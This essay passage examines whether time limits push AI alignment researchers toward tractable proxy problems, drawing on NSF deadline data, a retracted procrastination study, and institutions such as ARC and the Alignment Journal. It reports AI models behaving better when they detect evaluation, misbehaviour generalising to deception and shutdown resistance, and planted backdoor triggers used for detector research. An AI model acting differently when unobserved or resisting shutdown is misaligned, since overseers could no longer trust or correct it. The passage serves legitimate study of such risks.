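But a worst-case agenda can still consist of tractable projects. Researchers who want to get safe work out of untrusted models can use a current model as the saboteur and finish an experiment in one fellowship term. The Tuesday detector would probably fall under lie and deception detectors, an agenda with 11 outputs that the team coded as pessimistic. So it would look more ambitious than average, even though it leaves out five of the target problem's difficulties.

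The team also took 13 hard problems from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple and guessed which of them each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They matched 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 to the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. Only six would help to keep a system willing to accept correction, and none addresses plans too complex for humans to understand. Hidden aims therefore look like a popular subject, but the Tuesday detector would count in full here too, because the team was judging what each agenda would achieve if it worked on a superintelligence.

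None of this shows whether the mix has changed. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase must come from what they call looking harder. They also replaced the main categories, which means we can't follow an agenda's share from one year to the next.

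A more basic problem is that they admit to capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. Alice's months on eliciting latent knowledge would not appear in the review unless she wrote them up. A list of outputs includes only work that has already passed some kind of selection, so it would consist largely of tractable research even if half the field were working on hidden aims.

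Counting people avoids this problem, but the result depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The team estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Their estimates for eight of the nine theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. But most of the 500 belong to company teams that train models for release, and would be doing much the same work if nobody had ever worried about hidden aims. The field looks overwhelmingly practical if we include them, but the imbalance is much smaller if we don't.

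The mix can also change without anyone switching problems or leaving. Suppose half of a field works on target problems, the field grows by 20% a year, and every newcomer picks a proxy problem. After five years, only about 20% of the field would work on target problems. Someone who remembers the early field would see a drift, even though the number of people working on target problems hasn't changed.

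No published survey or bibliometric study appears to code safety research by the difficulty of its questions. Arb Research don't collate funding figures, and MATS's breakdown of its fellows' talks covers only the subjects of a single cohort. Researchers could measure the change by drawing 100 posts from each year of the AI Alignment Forum and asking readers who don't know the year to count how many of the five difficulties each project keeps. Until someone does this, the claim that research has shifted toward easier problems rests on the memories of people who were there. They may well be right, but we can't say how large the shift is.

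### Whether the move does harm

Some researchers think that problems in current models are the core of alignment, which would mean that theorists are the ones avoiding the real problem. Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026) quotes a strong statement of this view from an early Anthropic paper. According to the paper, most earlier alignment research dealt with very specialised systems, tested techniques on sub-problems, or was speculative. The paper argues that if researchers can work on a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that they had one only until large language models provided highly capable general models to study.

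There is some evidence for this view. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in many other ways, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. *AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial that accompanies the review, calls the discovery that bad traits go together the great safety finding of the year, and on balance good news. The finding is also relevant to the Tuesday detector. If a planted fault can spread into many behaviours, a low-compute experiment on a small model could restore one of the missing difficulties by studying something more like an aim than a single fault.

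The editorial also describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 58% of the time that it was being evaluated, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness, its rate of misbehaviour in scenarios designed to tempt it rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on noticing the test. This doesn't show that the model had a hidden aim, since changing its internal activity can disturb its behaviour in other ways. But researchers had found something close to concealment in a current model that they hadn't trained to conceal anything.

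DeepMind's history suggests that researchers shouldn't judge a problem by how easy it looks. Ngo recalls that its senior scientists had strong views about which insights would lead to AGI, and paid relatively little attention to early language models, which were more of an engineering effort. Training a chatbot on human feedback worked, though Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said he had expected it to fail because it "seemed too easy". But making a highly capable system safe is a different problem from building a useful chatbot, and a company can tell quickly whether a chatbot is useful.

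Researchers on the other side think that work on current models leaves out what makes alignment hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered theoretical alignment research, also simplified its problems, but it removed the incidental difficulties to isolate the hardest one. As Ngo recounts, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2015 that its research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". The fellow with the Tuesday detector instead removed the hardest difficulties to get something measurable.

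Ngo makes a similar complaint about scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check themselves. He expects most of this research to yield training data for today's models while being "not scalable enough to reliably oversee significantly more capable models". Wentworth, a severe critic of the field, has largely exempted one popular area, interpretability, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the outputs in the 2025 review. In late 2024 he thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected them to have.

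The two sides disagree mainly about what happens as models improve. According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that progress is generally smooth, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. If these assumptions hold, a method that stops working will probably fail a little at first, and researchers will have time to repair it. If they don't, a method could pass every test for years, creating false confidence, until a model became able to defeat it. Researchers could retest the same methods on each new generation of models. A gradual decline would be some evidence for the case for iterative alignment, but a clean record would fit both views.

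Ngo also describes a harm that has little to do with easy problems. He thinks safety researchers sped up AI development, notably because their work on training models with human feedback led to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in that work, doubts that the technique mattered much to ChatGPT. Either way, a detector of planted faults seems unlikely to speed up AI development. Ngo grants that someone should work on the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy, but he objects when that work interferes with preparing for harder cases.

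### Ngo's account of the pragmatic turn

In explaining how the field became practical, Ngo gives almost no role to conference dates or fellowship terms. He starts around 2015, when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was becoming active in the field. One early step was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano then argued that developers might build AGI with roughly the methods they already had, and that researchers should work out how to align such a system.

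By about 2018, researchers had made three related proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, including debate, the idea that Wentworth's Bob works on. They turned to training models on human feedback, which they saw as a first step. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved on to language models, and eventually contributed to the methods behind ChatGPT. In Ngo's view, they essentially never took the next step and kept working on what was meant to be a proxy.

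Ngo blames two habits. The first is that many researchers justified their projects by their effect on the arrival of AGI. Because the future could go in so many ways, almost anyone could find a scenario in which their favourite project helped, and people inside AI companies had strong reasons to find one. The second is that the community was reluctant to criticise powerful people, so bad arguments went unchallenged. Ngo includes himself. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once voted down a critical post because he was scared of alienating the company.

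The people in this story were mostly employees of well-funded companies, and they began turning to practical work before ten-week fellowships were common. Short deadlines are therefore unlikely to have started the shift, although they may have helped it spread. A fellow who has a week to choose among projects pitched by company researchers will usually continue the kind of work those researchers already do. Ngo does think another kind of time pressure matters, and suggests that many people need to panic less about short timelines before they can think clearly.

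His account is valuable because he worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. But it is a personal history with no counts of papers or people, and much of it concerns other people's motives, which he can't observe. After publishing it, he withdrew a claim about one of Amodei's papers in light of new evidence. Researchers may also have started working on existing methods for a more innocent reason. Ngo himself says Christiano turned out to be right on two important points, that AI would improve gradually and that existing methods would get close to AGI. Researchers who came to believe this had a good reason to work on those methods, regardless of who employed them.

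### Other explanations

Company priorities may affect even researchers who have never worked at a company. *AI in 2025* complains that the leading developers won't disclose which combination of safety techniques they use, so outsiders test the techniques one at a time. Even a researcher with a secure ten-year post would have this problem. Companies can also withhold their own results, which a review based on public information can't count. However, Arb Research quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that he rarely gets to assign anyone to anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Any chief executive might prefer to describe their company that way, and OpenAI can still influence what its researchers work on through whom it hires.

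Funders may favour research that produces visible results, however long the grant. A commenter on Ngo's essay says that in early 2023 a research group, ACS, discussed several ways to make language models more capable. The group chose not to publish or pursue them and continued its theoretical work on agents made up of other agents. It had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, and the commenter thinks the other path would probably have made it larger and its members better known. This is one group's view of its own history. But it shows that, because researchers get no credit for papers they decide not to write, funders could reduce the amount of theoretical work without setting deadlines.

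Better models made many experiments possible. Nobody could have studied how misbehaviour spreads through a language model before capable language models existed, and researchers would have moved to such questions even with unlimited time. This explanation is hard to separate from Ngo's, because in his account safety researchers at the companies helped build the models they then needed to study.

Researchers' training has probably changed too. When Ngo joined DeepMind, its safety team struggled to recruit and mainly hired people without a traditional machine learning background. For its experimental track, MATS now marks down applicants from distant fields. People who know how to train models will tend to choose problems that involve training models, and a longer grant would not change that unless they used it to learn something else.

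The explanations make different predictions about a researcher who suddenly gets five secure years.

| Explanation | Effect of five secure years | Where the drift should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | A move to harder problems | Fellows, students and people on short grants |
| Company priorities | Little, unless the researcher also leaves the company | Company staff and the people they mentor |
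| Funders' wish for visible results | Little, if the next funder will still judge by output | Independent researchers and small nonprofits |
| Access to capable models | None | Everywhere, soon after new models appear |
| Skills | Little at first, more if the researcher retrains | People trained mainly in machine learning |
| Honest change of view | None | Everywhere, following new evidence or arguments |

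Several of these causes could operate together, and the effect of a time limit may depend on the others. For example, a ten-week term holds back a researcher who already sees how to begin work on hidden aims much more than one who doesn't.

### A comparison that would identify the cause

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing narrowly admitted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. The same method would work for MATS's extensions if MATS ranks applicants by their reviewers' scores. For extensions, it would isolate the effect of time, because fellows just above and just below the cut-off would differ mainly in whether they got the extra months.

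This study would need a large sample. Suppose 20% of the fellows just below the line and 35% of those just above it work on target problems a year later. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 135 people on each side. In a cohort of 120, MATS turns down perhaps 25 applicants for an extension. If ten people on each side were close enough to the line to compare, three cohorts a year would provide 30 a side, and the study would take four and a half years. If the share above the line were 50% instead of 35%, the study would need only 36 a side and take a little over a year.

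The comparison would also miss much of the effect of a short term, because everyone near the cut-off has spent ten or twelve weeks trying to get an extension. If they all dropped work on hidden aims in the first week, the two groups would look the same, even though the need to win an extension had changed every project.

To measure that effect, MATS could randomly choose half of a cohort and guarantee them an extension on the first day, then compare the projects that the two halves chose. Most fellows get an extension anyway, so guaranteeing it to 60 people would require only about 15 more. With one cohort, the experiment could detect a rise in target problems from 20% to about 43%, and with three cohorts, a rise to about 33%. Mentors would also have to know about the guarantee, or they might go on proposing ten-week projects to everyone. Finding no difference could mean that time limits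 don't matter, or that an extra year is too short to make anyone attempt a hard problem.

To study the effect of longer periods, one could follow safety researchers before and after they win several years of funding and compare them with researchers who narrowly missed the same grant in the same year. The comparison would help separate the effect of the grant from that of other events at the time, such as the release of a much better model. The study would also need to include work outside the funded project, since a funder that selects ambitious proposals will have grantees who start ambitious work even if the funding doesn't change their choices.

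Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons for AI safety. MATS presumably still has its reviewers' scores from earlier extension decisions, and it tracks where its alumni work, so it could try the cut-off comparison on past cohorts.

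## The case that deadlines discipline vague research

Even if clocks push researchers towards smaller problems, the push may do them good, because someone with unlimited time can fail for years without finding out. Defenders of deadlines reason roughly like this:

1. People can work on a vague question for years without noticing that they are wrong.
2. A due date makes them commit to a claim that could turn out to be false.
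3. If the claim fails early, they can move on to something better.

A deadline can make researchers commit to a claim that doesn't test their underlying ideas. By week ten, the fellow with the Tuesday detector has claimed that it catches the planted fault. That could be true even if the fellow's ideas about hidden aims are completely wrong, and the deadline would not reveal the error.

### How vague questions hide mistakes

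Suppose a researcher believes that a model's hidden aims would leave some kind of structure in its internal activity. If they find structure, they take it as support, and if they find none, they decide it must be subtle. They could continue like this for years, because no result counts against the belief. A few days of experiments could refute a sharper claim, such as that models trained to pursue a secret aim show a certain pattern of activity that otherwise identical models don't.

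MIRI may be a real example. In 2017 it began a new research programme, and in 2018 it said it would not publish most of the work, so outsiders had little chance to point out mistakes. In 2020 it said the programme had not worked out.

MIRI spent years on work that others could hardly check or build on. A defender of deadlines can cite this, but it is a better argument for publishing. The lack of outside criticism came from keeping the work private. A private programme with a report due every three months would have had the same problem, while someone like Alice can post open-ended work on a forum and get replies within days. MIRI also reached its verdict on the work itself, after more than three years, which is less time than a typical PhD takes, and no conference or fellowship review forced it to. We can't tell whether a due date would have brought MIRI to the same conclusion sooner.

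### What happened when a funder dropped its deadlines

Since 2012, a growing number of US National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes have dropped their deadlines for grant proposals and let researchers submit whenever they like. Because these deadlines applied only to funding requests, NSF's experience can show whether a due date makes people write down a plan, but not whether it improves the research that follows.

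In 2015 NSF dropped the twice-yearly deadlines in four earth-science programmes. According to *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), a blog post quoting a news story in *Science*, they received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the 11 months from April 2015. At that rate they would have received about 357 in a full year, 56% fewer than in 2014.

Proposals to other NSF programmes also fell after deadlines were removed. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022), a review that NSF commissioned, reports decreases of between 35% and 63%, which lasted for years. However, a government shutdown in 2019 may also have reduced the number of proposals. Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, tried to correct for such events in two polar research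 programmes. They compared each one with a weighted combination of geoscience programmes that had kept their deadlines, chosen to match the polar programme's record before the change. After the change, each polar programme received 120 to 130 fewer proposals than this comparison predicted. Fesler and Fox call the analysis exploratory. They did not test for statistical significance, and they chose these two programmes from twelve after checking how well the earlier records matched.

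If most of the proposals that disappeared were hasty, the deadlines had been adding applications without disciplining research. In the polar programmes, the share of proposals that reviewers rated fair fell by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share rated best showed no consistent pattern. In engineering, the weakest group shrank from 35% to 30% of proposals and the strongest grew from 13% to 15%. But in biology, the top group shrank from about 29% to 22% over two years, and in a cybersecurity programme the lowest-rated group grew from 6% to 14%. Fox and colleagues rate the evidence from engineering, biology and cybersecurity as weak because none of those before-and-after studies could rule out other causes.

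Dropping a deadline could also raise the average quality of proposals slightly while losing many good ideas. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 proposals a year, of which 13% are exceptional. If it drops its deadline, loses 56% of its proposals and sees the exceptional share rise to 15%, the number of exceptional proposals falls from 130 to 66. That might suit a funder that can afford only 60 grants, but it might not suit a field that needs unusual ideas about hidden aims, unless the missing applicants would simply apply later.

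Many NSF staff expected people to write better proposals without a deadline. One told Fox and colleagues that the old system forced applicants to hand in "something half baked". But one researcher missed having a due date so much that they agreed a personal deadline with an NSF programme director.

These figures are reasonable evidence that deadlines get people to write down plans they would otherwise postpone or drop. That may be useful in alignment, because a researcher who is worried about hidden aims and has to describe a project on them must at least say what they would do first. A proposal takes weeks to write and needs no results, so its deadline puts less pressure on the author to choose an easy problem than a conference deadline would. Funders can still create that pressure through their criteria, for instance by asking for tangible outputs within six months.

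NSF now seems to worry more about short awards harming research than about long ones doing so. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion in total, including one specifically for ambitious research in computing. NSF encouraged researchers with ambitious questions to request up to five years of support, so that they could pursue them "instead of producing incremental results to secure the next award". It also wants researchers to make more use of short grants to test new ideas quickly, and it plans experiments on whether award length and review methods affect the quality and ambition of the results. These experiments could provide much better evidence than the proposal counts.

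### Do people do better work to a deadline?

Fox and colleagues also reviewed 82 studies of deadlines outside grant-making and concluded that people generally complete more tasks when they have a deadline, but the evidence for this is limited. They rated eight of the 15 studies of task completion as high quality, and in five of those eight, people under more deadline pressure completed more. But most of the eight compared a short deadline with a longer one. Only two, both about answering surveys, compared a deadline with none or with a vague one, and they found opposite effects.

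The tasks were also simple, such as booking a hotel room, returning a product or giving to charity. A set of studies by Janakiraman and Ordóñez suggests that this matters, because deadlines encouraged people to act when the burden was small compared with the benefits and discouraged them when it was large. If the same is true of research, a ten-week deadline would help someone finish the table of comparisons but might discourage them from starting on hidden aims.

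For two decades, the best-known evidence that deadlines improve work came from Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In one experiment, 60 students had three weeks to correct errors in three texts. Those with weekly deadlines made 136 corrections on average, and those with a single final deadline made 71. Students who chose their own deadlines fell in between. In another study, professionals on a course at MIT wrote three short papers, and the class with evenly spaced deadlines got higher final grades than the class that set its own. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate, but that the deadlines they set themselves only partly solve the problem.

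The proofreading experiment is now weak evidence that deadlines improve performance. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated it with 124 participants and found that deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of errors caught, the days late or the payment. The sample was only large enough to detect effects as large as the original ones, so the replication could have missed a modest benefit. Two earlier experiments found that deadlines could do harm. In one, Burger and colleagues paid people $95 to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, compared with about 40% when they also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, Bisin and Hyndman found that people with strict deadlines put off the work, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time.

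Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, then examined data files that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they noticed that 18 of the 20 students with a single final deadline had exactly the same scores on all three texts as another student. The students also rarely rounded their estimates of how many minutes they had spent, although people normally do. They concluded that someone had severely tampered with the proofreading data or fabricated them. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), they found that 13 of the 49 final grades in one MIT class did not follow from the students' marks, and that 12 of the 13 differences favoured the paper's hypothesis.

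Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, accepted this evidence and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal did so on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that he could not explain them from his records or memory.

Fox and colleagues wrote their review before any of this came out. The proofreading experiment was the only study of work quality they described as high quality, so their already mixed evidence is now weaker. Most of the remaining studies are poorly controlled. In one, students got better grades when they had two weeks for an assignment instead of four, but the two groups took the course in different years. The main exception is a randomised study of more than 1,200 journal reviewers, in which those with a shorter deadline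 wrote reviews of similar length and agreed with the editor about as often.

One result did hold up in the replication: about nine in ten participants who could set binding deadlines for themselves did so. Wertenbroch points out that other studies have also found a demand for such commitments. Fellows and students may similarly feel they need a deadline. But participants who set their own deadlines did no better than those without any, so wanting a deadline is poor evidence that it helps.

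The episode also weakens the idea that definite claims expose mistakes. Ariely and Wertenbroch's claim was precise, and anyone with sixty volunteers could have tested it. Instead, other researchers cited the paper more than 2,100 times over 24 years. Hyndman had the files in 2006 but began the replication with Bisin only in 2023. A precise claim makes a mistake easier to find, but someone still has to look, and a field that rushes from one deadline to the next may have few people with the time.

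### Concrete plans and smaller goals

Some psychological evidence suggests that an approaching deadline makes people more definite. In a 1988 study that Fox and colleagues describe, Gersick observed that groups moved from discussing what they could do to doing it about halfway through a project, however long the project was. People also tend to think abstractly about distant tasks and practically about near ones. As their thinking becomes more practical, they find it easier to start, and they lower their goals to what seems feasible.

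The same process could therefore make a fellow's plan definite while narrowing the problem. With the Tuesday detector, the steps that made the project easier to carry out and check also removed parts of the original question.

Fox and colleagues summarise theories of motivation in which people close the gap between a goal and their progress either by working or by lowering the goal. In these theories, people can quietly lower a vague or private goal, but once they have publicly committed to a specific one, only progress closes the gap. A deadline could therefore discipline a researcher who has told others exactly what they are trying to find out, while someone with a vague goal could meet the same deadline by changing the question. Fox and colleagues found no research on goals that are partly specific and partly vague, such as writing the best possible proposal by a fixed date. Most research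 projects have goals like this.

Creativity might suffer even if people finish more, but the evidence for this is also weak. None of the four studies in the review's section on creativity met its standard for high quality.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amabile, Mueller and colleagues (2002) | Daily diaries of 177 people on creative projects | Slightly less creative thinking in the days after high time pressure, but longer working hours |
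| Baer and Oldham (2006) | Employees' reports of their own time pressure and creativity | Less creativity under pressure, except that moderate pressure helped people whose employers supported creativity |
| Noefer and colleagues (2009) | Time pressure and ratings of new ideas by employees and supervisors | More new ideas under pressure |
| Chae and colleagues (2015) | Research teams and temporary teams fixing urgent problems | Research teams spent more time thinking alone, while temporary teams looked for someone with the answer |

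All four confound the effect of deadlines with the effect of the job, since people whose work allows more new ideas may also have more urgent work. The contrast between the two kinds of team may be relevant to alignment. Asking an expert is a good way to meet a deadline if an expert knows the answer, but nobody yet knows how to find hidden aims in a highly capable model.

### What Alice learns from failing early

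The strongest argument for deadlines is that failure gives people useful information. When Alice has to leave after one term, she learns early that she is making no progress on eliciting latent knowledge. She can then move to technical governance, where she may be far more useful, instead of struggling for five years.

How much Alice learns from a deadline depends on what it requires. In the invented example where half of the target problems are impossible, ten weeks without a result raised the chance that a researcher's problem was impossible only from 50% to 53%. The deadline could instead require a first step that a workable approach should manage and a hopeless one usually would not. Alice might have to show, on a toy version of the warehouse, that her approach can distinguish a real recording from a fake when the system controls the cameras. The table compares three possible requirements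 for a ten-week deadline, assuming that half of all approaches are workable. The numbers are again made up.

| What the deadline asks for | Chance that a workable approach passes | Chance that a hopeless approach passes | Chance that an approach is hopeless, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result on the target problem | 10% | 0% | 53% |
| A first step that keeps the main difficulty | 80% | 20% | 80% |
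| A result on a proxy problem that leaves it out | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Alice learns as much from one term spent on a test that keeps the main difficulty as from about thirteen terms (two and a half years) without a result. The test also wrongly rejects only 20% of workable approaches, compared with 90% if she has to produce a result. This is the discipline that defenders of deadlines have in mind. The proxy result, produced under the same deadline, gives everyone something to show but doesn't help identify which approaches are worth continuing.

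In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a related argument for proxy tasks and time-boxed exploration. A proxy task is a concrete test of progress toward a larger goal. In time-boxed exploration, researchers work on an idea for a fixed period and then decide whether to continue. The deadline comes before they have spent much time on the idea, so if it fails they lose weeks instead of years.

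The proposal depends on choosing proxy tasks where approaches that would help with the target problem are more likely to succeed. Nobody can check this directly for systems that don't exist yet. Some approaches might also fail every short test until late. A researcher who wants to understand a whole network in detail may have nothing useful for years, and a series of time-boxes would eliminate that project just as the ten-week gate eliminates target problems.

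Another argument for tractable work has little to do with deadlines. Researchers must notice a safety problem, define it, find a way to measure it and then improve on their first solutions. Work that begins by assuming a superintelligence gets very little feedback at any of these stages. Designing the first measure of a problem may take a few months and still have large effects, because many others can then work on it. But if the measure leaves out the main difficulty, their work will leave it out too. The assumptions of an easy project therefore need more scrutiny when many others may build on it.

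### What the gate asks

The same deadline can push a researcher in opposite directions, depending on what the reviewers ask. If they ask only what she produced, they will favor the Tuesday detector over almost anything Alice could do in ten weeks. The detector may lose that advantage if they also ask whether the work still bears on the target problem.

| What the researcher brings | "What did you produce?" | "Does this still bear on the target problem?" |
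|---|---|---|
| The Tuesday detector with its comparison table | A strong answer | Only if the researcher can say which missing difficulty to restore next |
| Experiments on evasive models, with some results unexplained | A weak answer | Yes |
| Alice's account of why the obvious approaches fail | A weak answer | Yes, and it may save others from trying them |
| A search for an unplanted aim that found nothing | No answer | Yes, if the researcher has shown that the search would find a planted one |
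| Three years of notes on hidden aims, with no claim that could be false | No answer | Impossible to tell |

The second question also exposes the vague research that deadlines are supposed to cure, because someone who can't say what would count against their ideas can't show that the ideas have anything to do with hidden aims. A proxy can help answer this question. In the fellowship example, the fellow searched for an unplanted aim, found nothing in three days and couldn't tell whether there was nothing to find. Planting the Tuesday fault and running the same search on it would have shown whether the method could find anything at all. The planted fault would have served as a check on the harder project instead of replacing it.

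Most existing gates combine the two questions but weight them differently. MATS research plans, for example, earned points for explaining how a project would reduce a threat. In practice, strong results can easily make up for weak relevance, because judges can count results more easily than they can assess relevance. But if relevance had the greater weight, people with no results would claim that their work was highly relevant, and researchers are good at finding some scenario in which their project helps.

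At the start of a term, a researcher could write down the target question, the difficulties the project leaves out and a result that would make them give up the approach. At the end, a reviewer could compare the outcome with that list. The researcher could still change the question, but would have to do so openly because the goal would be specific and public. Writing the list would take a few hours, and the reviewer would need to know the subject well enough to notice when the project had dropped a difficulty.

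Alice could pass such a review without a positive result, and could use it to decide whether to leave. Bob, who has toy results on debate, would find it harder, because he would have to say what he would expect to see by now if debate were never going to work on questions the human judge can't check.

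## Institutions that protect slow research

In a few hours, a researcher can write down a target question and the difficulties a project leaves out. Alice would still need an income during the months when she has nothing else to show, and somewhere to publish what she learns about eliciting latent knowledge. Some institutions try to help by extending or removing time limits. But time limits also help funders notice when a project has stalled, so a funder that removes them needs another way to find out.

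### Funding people for years at a time

Long-term funding for individual researchers, like HHMI's, gives them more time between grant renewals and lets them change projects. No funder appears to offer this kind of support to AI safety researchers in 2026. People in the field who have long-term security mostly seem to get it from universities or from programmes for AI research in general. For example, the senior editors of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, include professors at MIT, UCL and Stanford and the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Another editor, Daniel Murfet, left the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne for alignment research, and now leads research at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn.

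Long-term funding for individual researchers is expensive, but not extremely so. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), five years cost £750,000. The £27 million that UK AISI awarded in its first round would then support 36 people for that long, compared with the 60 or more projects it funded.

Choosing whom to fund is harder in AI safety than it was for HHMI, which could look for scientists who had already done the kind of work it wanted more of. Nobody has a record of success on hidden aims in highly capable models, so a funder would probably go by papers and citations, and might pick the people who are best at proxy problems. The evidence for this design also comes from scientists who were already excellent and close to tenure, so giving five years of funding to someone straight out of a fellowship would be much less tested.

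HHMI judged renewals partly on papers. Alice may have no papers, so a panel would have to ask which approaches she has ruled out and whether her reasons would convince someone who had hoped those approaches would work. A funder could hold this review in the third year of a five-year term, so that a researcher who failed it would still have two years to find other work.

### The Alignment Research Center

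A research organisation with its own agenda can protect its staff from several time pressures at once, because they don't each need to win grants or publish at conferences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is a good example in alignment theory. ARC doesn't appear to publish how long its funding lasts, so it better illustrates the effect of an independent agenda than that of multi-year funding.

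ARC first worked on eliciting latent knowledge. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that the idea made sense as philosophy but that they had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. ARC has since reorganised its research around what it calls the matching sampling principle.

Sampling is the usual way to find out how often a network does something. The researcher runs it on *n* random inputs and takes the average, and the typical error is

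σ / √*n*

where σ measures how much the output varies between inputs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much computing. ARC wants algorithms that work out the answer from the network's internal structure and are at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

This matters most for rare behaviour. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it. An extreme case would be a model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it. An algorithm that could find the fault by analysing the network's structure would not need to trigger it. According to *Competing with sampling*, an ARC post, people do not have to understand the explanation the algorithm uses, which may be as large as the network. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for explanations that people can follow.

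ARC had earlier published a paper on backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, like the word "Tuesday" in the planted fault. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms, proofs and experiments for a simple type of untrained network with random weights. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

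Comparing its methods with sampling lets ARC judge progress without relying on its own opinion. Without that comparison, outsiders would mostly have to rely on people like Michael Winer, an ARC researcher who is well placed to know but not neutral. He wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first interned at ARC in 2022.

The measurable problem is still a proxy, and in some ways it is further from hidden aims than the Tuesday detector is, because a random network has no aims to hide. A critic could say that ARC drifted toward an easier problem even though no conference or fellowship pushed it there. In ARC's latest account of its agenda, Winer instead says that the principle led to many concrete technical problems, and that progress on those made the larger picture clearer. If the random networks are a step toward the original problem, ARC should next restore the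 difficulties they leave out, starting with training. It has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, though these are tiny compared with a modern language model.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has returned as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he plans to spend most of the next six months on ARC's agenda, which he calls an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment. He wants to explain what networks do and use those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. Six months is short, but he chose the period himself and can decide what to do when it ends.

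A funder looking at ARC in 2024 would have had a hard time telling whether it was making slow progress or was stuck. ARC had published some theory but had not solved the problem it started with, and it had paused hiring that January. Its output would have been a poor guide, so the funder might have asked whether ARC could explain what was wrong with its earlier approaches. Winer mentions a public discussion of the obstacles in ARC's agenda, which is a good sign. MIRI kept most of its research programme private, which gave outsiders much less evidence to judge by. An organisation with a secure budget can hide a failure for years, even from itself, unless it regularly publishes where it is stuck.

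### A journal for arguments that outlast the model

The Alignment Journal accepts submissions at any time instead of setting conference deadlines. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, want papers that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. Theorems qualify, as do conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong".

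The Alignment Journal's editors reject benchmark papers without review, so they would not accept the fellow's table of fifteen entries. They ask for negative results, including failed attempts to formalise a problem when the author can explain the failure, so Alice's account of why the obvious approaches to eliciting latent knowledge fail would finally have a venue. The evasion experiments would need a claim that applies beyond the fellow's three small models, such as an argument about which kinds of detector a model can learn to evade.

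Research that takes a long time can still be reviewed quickly, and the Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper to work quickly and well. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper that arrives two weeks early would earn $1,200. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The speed bonus could discourage reviewers from spending an extra two weeks checking a difficult proof. Some reviewers, including most staff of government bodies such as UK AISI, can't accept the money.

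Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. One of them writes a "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's contribution, caveats and weaknesses. A trial at a 2025 conference shows how this might help with proxy problems. Rif Saurous wrote an abstract for a paper that modelled how general ability grows with a network's size. He listed what the model left out, including the training process and the supply of data, and wrote that it was unclear how far to believe the model. A similar abstract for the Tuesday detector could list its five assumptions where every reader would see them, making it harder for later papers to cite the score alone. The authors can object, but their last resort is to withdraw the paper.

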